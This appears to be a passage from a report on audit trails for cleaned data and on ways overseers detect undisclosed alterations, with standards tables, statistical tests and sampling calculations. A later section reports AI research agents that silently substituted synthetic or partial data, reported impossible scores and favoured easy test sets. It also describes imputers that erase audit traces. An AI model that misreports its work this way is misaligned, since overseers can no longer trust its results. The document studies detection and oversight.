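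ISO/IEC 24970 deals specifically with logging in AI systems and offers a common structure for recording events. This structure is more useful for reconstructing a particular hour, because an event can be as small as one replaced reading. Someone still has to decide that replacing a reading counts as an event and make the cleaning program write to the log, even if that program isn't part of the AI system.

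The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has published provenance standards for data that organisations buy, sell or share. The standards body OASIS formed a committee in 2025 to develop them further. Under the standards, a supplier fills in fields for the source of a data set, when and how it was created, and what the buyer may do with it. The fields can show that one data set was made from another, so a buyer could learn that the store's cleaned file for March came from a raw file, but not which readings differ between the two.

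Labels still help buyers who are choosing among hundreds of data sets and can't inspect every value. A label that points to the raw file can also help an investigator find it, but only if someone has kept the file. W3C's PROV model can describe the history of a single value, but it doesn't require anyone to record that history.

Health records have a more detailed standard, ISO 27789. Its 2026 draft revision, *Health informatics*, calls for a secure audit record each time a user reads, creates, updates or archives data in a patient's electronic record. The 2021 edition keeps medical content out of the audit record and stores only links to the relevant parts of the patient's file. This protects privacy, because staff can review access logs without seeing diagnoses. But an overseer can recover a changed value only if the health-record system still holds the old version. The draft also refers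 to actions by a user, so, like Part 11, it leaves unclear whether background software is covered.

### Where the duties stop

The strongest general wording comes from finance. Since a 2022 amendment, US securities rules have let brokers store required records either in a form that nobody can rewrite or with a complete audit trail. The trail must include all modifications and deletions and allow someone to re-create the original record. It must identify the individual responsible only "if applicable", so it must still include changes made by software. The rule doesn't require brokers to record the reason for a change.

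The table applies the four questions to each rule. "Upstream cleaning" means automated cleaning done before the data enters the record or system that the rule covers.

| Rule | Keep the original? | Log each change? | Give a reason? | Does it reach upstream cleaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Part 11 | Yes, once recorded | Yes, for operators' changes | No | No |
| FDA guidance (2018) | Yes | Yes | Yes, for reprocessed results | Partly, within the company |
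| EU Annex 11 (2011) | Not expressly | Depends on a risk assessment | Yes | Only as a check on data transfers |
| EU Annex 11 (draft) | Old values from manual changes | Manual changes | Yes, for manual changes | Not expressly |
| EU Annex 22 (draft) | Only the data used in the test | Changes to stored test data | Yes, for cleaning test data | Partly, through the duty to justify cleaning |
| EU AI Act | No | Not expressly | No | Only as a description of the method |
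| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | No | Only criteria for choosing a method | Only as a documented process |
| Data & Trust Alliance standards | No | No | No | Only as a label on the data set |
| US securities rules | Yes, or be able to re-create it | Yes, if the broker relies on an audit trail | No | No |

No rule in the table clearly gets a yes on all four questions. The last column is the weakest because most of these duties begin when data enters a particular system or becomes a particular kind of record, and cleaning can happen earlier, in a sensor, a gateway or a supplier's software. Lawmakers can be more precise in narrower rules, when they have a specific loss in mind. For example, the flight-recorder rule sets a test for reversing a filter, and California requires the AI's first draft of a police report to be kept.

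The answers also depend on who owns the data. If the vaccine store belonged to an EU wholesaler, guidelines on distributing medicines would apply. They require anyone who alters a document to sign and date the change and leave the original readable, a rule that suits handwritten records but is harder to apply to software. If the same building stored cheese, food safety law would require temperature records in many cases, but not necessarily a history of every value that software had changed.

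Many other records have no such protection, because neither the US nor the EU appears to have a general law that requires organisations to keep original values when they clean data. A weather network, a warehouse operator or a company that trains a low-risk AI system can usually overwrite its own readings, unless a contract, a funder or a court order requires it to keep the originals. Some of the environmental networks described earlier keep every original anyway, but others don't, and an outsider who receives only their cleaned files has no legal right to anything more.

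## Detecting undisclosed cleaning afterwards

An overseer who has only the cleaned file can still look for signs that software changed it. Cleaned data is often tidier than raw sensor readings, and the overseer can measure how tidy it is. But every such sign can also have an innocent cause, so it justifies asking for the original values but doesn't prove that anyone replaced them.

### Traces in the data

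| Trace | Cleaning that can leave it | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Too little variance | Imputation with averages, replaced outliers, smoothing | A better compressor, or a door that stayed shut |
| Too few gaps | Any imputation | A logger that saves readings during an outage and sends them later |
| Repeated values | Carrying the last value forward | A coarse or stuck sensor |
| Odd final digits | Averaging, interpolation | Conversion between units |
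| Excess correlation between neighbouring readings | Smoothing | Air or a probe that warms up slowly |
| Disagreement with a second sensor | Any replaced value | Different positions, calibrations or clocks |

Imputation often reduces variance, so an auditor can compare the scatter in a suspicious stretch with that in the surrounding hours. *ARIMA_PLUS* (2025), which describes a forecasting tool in Google's BigQuery database, notes that interpolated values are typically much smoother than nearby readings because they leave out the noise.

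Gaps are easiest to judge when the auditor knows how often they should occur. If a radio link loses 2% of messages, a month of five-minute readings from the vaccine store should have about 173 gaps, and a file with none needs an explanation. The auditor can also compare sites. *The Tethys Dataset* (2026), a collection of hourly water-meter readings, includes four outages that interrupted readings from every building at once. If one building's series had no gap during such an outage, somebody probably filled in the missing values, unless that meter stored its readings in its own memory. The collection also shows that repeated values are hard to interpret, because a counter that stops rising may mean that nobody used any water or that the meter stalled, and the auditor can't tell which from the data alone.

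Final digits can reveal values that a device couldn't have produced. A probe that measures in steps of 0.0625 °C may give 5.06 or 5.13 after rounding to two decimals, but never 5.10. However, unit conversion can also produce suspicious patterns. A device that measures in whole degrees Fahrenheit and converts to Celsius with one decimal never produces a final digit of 5.

The pattern of correlations between readings is more useful for detecting smoothing than their size. If the original errors are independent, a five-point average gives neighbouring values a correlation of 0.8, which falls in equal steps to zero for values five readings apart. A low-pass filter with an *α* of 0.25 gives correlations of 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 and so on. Unfiltered readings from a store full of cold boxes can show much the same pattern as the low-pass filter, because the store's temperature changes slowly. An auditor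 therefore has a decent chance of recognising a moving average, but could easily mistake readings from a slow store for filtered ones.

A constant difference between two sensors usually means little, since a probe near the door may always read 0.3 °C higher. If the difference jumps to 5 °C for three readings and then returns to 0.3 °C, the auditor should ask for the original readings, though a brief draught at the door could also explain the jump.

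False alarms add up when an overseer checks many sites. Suppose the operators of 10 out of 1,000 vaccine stores secretly clean their data. The overseer runs six independent tests, each of which wrongly flags 1% of honest stores. Even if the tests catch all ten dishonest stores, they also flag about 58 honest ones, so only about one in seven flagged stores has secretly cleaned data.

### Imputers that add realistic noise

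These tests work best on crude cleaning. The BigQuery tool has an optional step that adds correlated noise to the interpolated values. This step has a legitimate purpose, because a series with many smooth fills would understate the real variation, but it also removes the trace that an auditor would look for.

A perfect imputer would leave no statistical trace at all. Suppose it draws the missing values from exactly the distribution that real readings follow, given the rest of the file. Then

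*P*(*Y*obs) × *P*(*Y*mis | *Y*obs) = *P*(*Y*obs, *Y*mis),

and the right-hand side is the distribution of complete, genuine files. Any test that uses only the file will raise an alarm equally often for filled and genuine files. The individual values can still be badly wrong. A fill of 5.1 may be entirely typical of the store even if the air was at 10.2.

Real imputers are imperfect but can already defeat some of the tests. In *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI*, Frolov and Kravchenko (2026) recorded the idle noise of a common laboratory instrument and asked ChatGPT's data-analysis tool for new noise with the same frequency spectrum. The spectrum determines how strongly neighbouring readings correlate, so a test for excess correlation would not flag the synthetic noise. The tool also added a peak to real nanowire measurements. By changing only a strip a few pixels wide,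 it made ordinary data look like evidence of a major physics discovery.

The tool was worse at keeping long series of measurements consistent, and it couldn't reliably return to an earlier version of the data. Frolov and Kravchenko therefore recommend that laboratories share large volumes of original data, where inconsistencies are harder to avoid. This is good advice, but the protection may not last, because an agent can write a program that makes the same change in thousands of files, and Frolov and Kravchenko expect the tools to improve.

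Models may continue to have trouble reproducing the relationships between columns for a while. In *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, three recent language models generated records of hip-fracture patients from summary statistics. The average age was 85.6 in the real data and between 85.6 and 85.8 in the generated data, but the correlations between columns differed substantially from the real ones. The summary statistics did not include those correlations, though, so an imputer trained on complete records would probably do better.

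Flagging cleaned values avoids the problem. *HyFAD* (2026), which presents a learned imputer for time series, calls for a clear distinction between imputed and observed values.

### Independent sensors, sealed samples and inserted faults

An overseer who can prepare in advance has better options than searching for traces, for example installing an independent sensor that writes to storage the cleaning software can't reach. The sensor covers every minute, including rare events, but its accuracy is limited. If both it and the original sensor have a random error of 0.2 °C, the difference between their readings has a random error of about 0.28 °C. A reading changed from 10.2 to 5.1 °C would stand out, but one changed from 8.1 to 7.9 °C would not, although it hides a breach.

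Another option is a sealed sample. Before any cleaning, the logger picks readings at random and copies them to a place where the cleaning software can't change them or find out which ones were picked. The overseer later compares them with the cleaned file. Sealing everything would be simpler for a single vaccine store, but a sample makes sense for vibration data or audio, where a full copy would take a lot of space to store or time to check. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) uses random sampling for a related problem, in which a customer wants to check that a storage company still has the original data without downloading it all. The customer keeps only a small, fixed amount of information for the check.

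The third option is to insert known faults and see whether they survive, without waiting for a real emergency. An engineer could warm the probe for ten minutes at a random time while the store is empty, then look for the warm spell in the final record. If the software erases half of all warm spells, the chance that five inserted ones all survive is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The inserted spells have to resemble real ones, and the engineer must keep a separate list of them so that nobody later throws away good vaccine because of a test.

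Inserted faults can also show which auditors to trust. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) took 280 small tables of scientific data and put one fault into each of 140. A fixed program written from the data's documentation flagged 92 of the faulty tables and none of the clean ones. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, read each table four times and flagged 65 faulty tables and four clean ones. Together they flagged 112 of the 140 faulty tables.

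The model found some faults that the program had no rule for. In one table, it flagged an average radius of 1.6 as impossible for atoms whose radii spanned 135 picometres. But it missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows and all 20 with a shuffled column, because detecting those faults requires comparing many rows. Using the model and the program together is better than using either alone, although the tables in this test had only 120 rows and the faults were artificial.

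### How many records to compare

If the software has altered a fraction *p* of the records, and the file is much larger than the sample, *n* random records are all unaltered with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. As with an agent's copying errors, the chance of at least one alteration is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1% of records were altered and 300 are compared, the chance of finding at least one altered record is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.049, or about 95%. The smallest sample that reaches 95% must satisfy 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, which rounds up to 299 records.

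The calculation holds only if every record has the same chance of selection and the cleaning software cannot identify the sealed ones, which it could otherwise leave alone. The originals must enter the sealed store before any cleaning and stay unchanged there. The comparison must also detect every alteration, so the two versions need matching times, units and rounding.

The first formula does not apply when whole hours are sealed instead of single readings. Twenty-five hours contain 300 of the store's readings. But if 1% of a month's readings were altered and all the alterations fell within eight hours, a random choice of 25 hours would include at least one of those eight only about 25% of the time.

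The biggest limitation is that the calculation assumes 1% of records were altered, but the software may need to alter far fewer to hide a breach. The next table is calculated for a month of 8,640 readings, sampled without repeats.

| Readings altered | Chance that 300 sealed readings include one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 86 (about 1%) | 95% | about 295 |
| 9 | 27% | about 2,450 |
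| 3 | 10% | about 5,460 |
| 1 | 3.5% | 8,208 |

If the software replaced only the readings of 9.6, 10.2 and 9.4 °C, a sealed random sample of 300 readings would miss all three nine times out of ten. The logger should also seal every reading above 8.0 °C. This simple rule needs almost no storage and covers the changes an overseer would most want to find. The random sample is still useful for finding changes that nobody anticipated.

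### AI research systems that changed their data

In 2025 Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source AI systems that run experiments and write papers about them. The task was to decide whether sequences of symbols followed a hidden rule. To detect cheating, the researchers secretly gave 20% or 30% of the test examples wrong labels, so an honest method should have scored at most about 80% or 70%. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, The AI Scientist v2 sometimes reported scores of 95% or even 100%.

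The reason was visible in the systems' code and logs. The AI Scientist v2 had used only part of the data or made up its own in five of its 20 runs, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. Agent Laboratory used only part of the data in one of its 20 runs and synthetic data in another, and disclosed neither. Its log listed faster training or prototyping as the reason for the synthetic data, which sounds more like a shortcut than a plan to deceive.

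Only four of those seven runs could be identified by their impossible scores. Two others scored barely above their ceilings, at 80.3% and 71%, and one scored an ordinary 66%. Someone who checked only for results that were too good would have missed the synthetic data behind the 66% score.

The researchers also found that Agent Laboratory tended to choose the first four test sets in a list. The AI Scientist v2 chose easy ones 47% of the time when it could see the best published scores, compared with 18% when it couldn't. Both systems' choice of metrics was sometimes hard to explain, but the researchers found no evidence of intentional misuse. In another test, they gave each system five versions of an experiment and reversed the test scores, so that the version with the worst training results appeared to do best on the test. The reversal increased how often The AI Scientist v2 picked that version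 from 0% to 49%, and how often Agent Laboratory did from 1% to 10%.

They then had a language model look for four kinds of fault in finished projects. They used 200 projects for each kind, half of them faulty, and had inserted some of the faults by hand.

| Evidence given to the auditor | Accuracy | F1 score | Faulty projects caught | Sound projects wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 51% | 0.48 | 47% | 44% |
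| Paper, logs and code | 74% | 0.75 | 78% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did about as well as chance. Logs and code helped most with data leakage, in which a system uses test data that it shouldn't, and raised accuracy on those cases from 45.5% to 80%. But the false alarm rate of 30% is high. If only 5% of papers were faulty, about one in eight flagged papers would actually be faulty.

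These models are now old. The auditor was a May 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the code for The AI Scientist v2. Current models would presumably do better in both rows. The gap between the rows should last longer, because even an excellent auditor can't find a substitution that the paper omits and that didn't visibly affect the results.

*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 96 newer AI-written research reports and their code. It found no report that claimed to use a dataset when its code used synthetic data or only a small part of that dataset. That is encouraging, but 28 reports had other inconsistencies, such as a method that differed from its description. The study also began with 188 projects and excluded 92 because evidence was missing, usually a dataset or a trained model, so nobody knows how many of those had problems.

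An adapted version of the 2025 auditor, running on GPT-5.4, caught all 28 inconsistent projects, but only because it flagged 94 of the 96. The auditor wasn't designed for this task, so the result reflects the adaptation more than progress since 2025. Shen and colleagues built their own auditor, ReAgent, which compares each claim with the code and then tries to rerun the experiment. The comparison with the code caught 23 of the 28 and wrongly flagged 16 of the other 68. Rerunning alone would not have been enough, because in eight of the 33 projects where it reproduced the reported numbers, the code didn't do what the report claimed.

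The organisation of the logs matters too. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a test in which researchers altered 25 claims to exaggerate results and asked AI auditors to find them. The auditors were more accurate with DiscoveryAgent's records than with those of two other systems, one of which left an unstructured folder of logs, code and figures. The gap was larger for weaker auditing models. The developers were testing their own product, but it is plausible that an auditor finds more in a well-organised record.

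### Right answers from wrong computations

An agent can get the right answer from a wrong computation. Suppose a pharmacist asks which of a company's vaccine stores was warmest in March, excluding those under repair. The agent omits the exclusion but still names the right store, because the ones under repair happened to be cold. The same query could return the wrong store in April if a store under repair were the warmest then.

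Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, propose seven checks on the record of such a computation:

- It states every choice that affects the answer, such as filters and time periods.
- It contains a query or program that someone can run.
- The tables and columns it refers to exist.
- Its operations match the question.
- Running it again on the same data gives the same result.
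- The agent's answer follows from that result.
- A reviewer can inspect it.

RADAR, described earlier, checks an agent's operations during the work. These checks can also be applied afterwards, provided that someone kept the record.

Dutta and Moharir gave 100 database questions to Claude Haiku 4.5 under three kinds of instruction. They automatically checked whether each query ran, referred to real columns, matched the operations in a reference query and supported the answer.

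| Instruction | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid record | 95% interval for that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the query directly | 20 | 11 (55%) | 32–77% |
| Summarise the steps first | 22 | 13 (59%) | 36–79% |
| Fill in a structured plan first | 24 | 11 (46%) | 26–67% |

About half of the correct answers therefore failed the checks. The intervals are too wide to show which instruction is best. The true share of wrong computations is probably lower, because the checker could reject a correct query written differently from the reference. Haiku 4.5 is a small model that answered fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly, so the rates may not apply to stronger agents. The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that an overseer can't use correct answers as evidence of correct computations.

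Even a valid record covers only what the agent did with the data it received. If the cleaning software has already replaced the vaccine store's three high readings, an agent can write a correct query, pass all seven checks and wrongly report no breaches in March.

Dong measured a similar weakness in checks that compare a report with its own supporting files. An automated check caught all 49 reports that didn't match their results file or log, but none of the 25 in which the same false number appeared in all three places. A language model flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the right answer from the code. That method wouldn't work for the 10.2, because no code can recalculate what a sensor measured.
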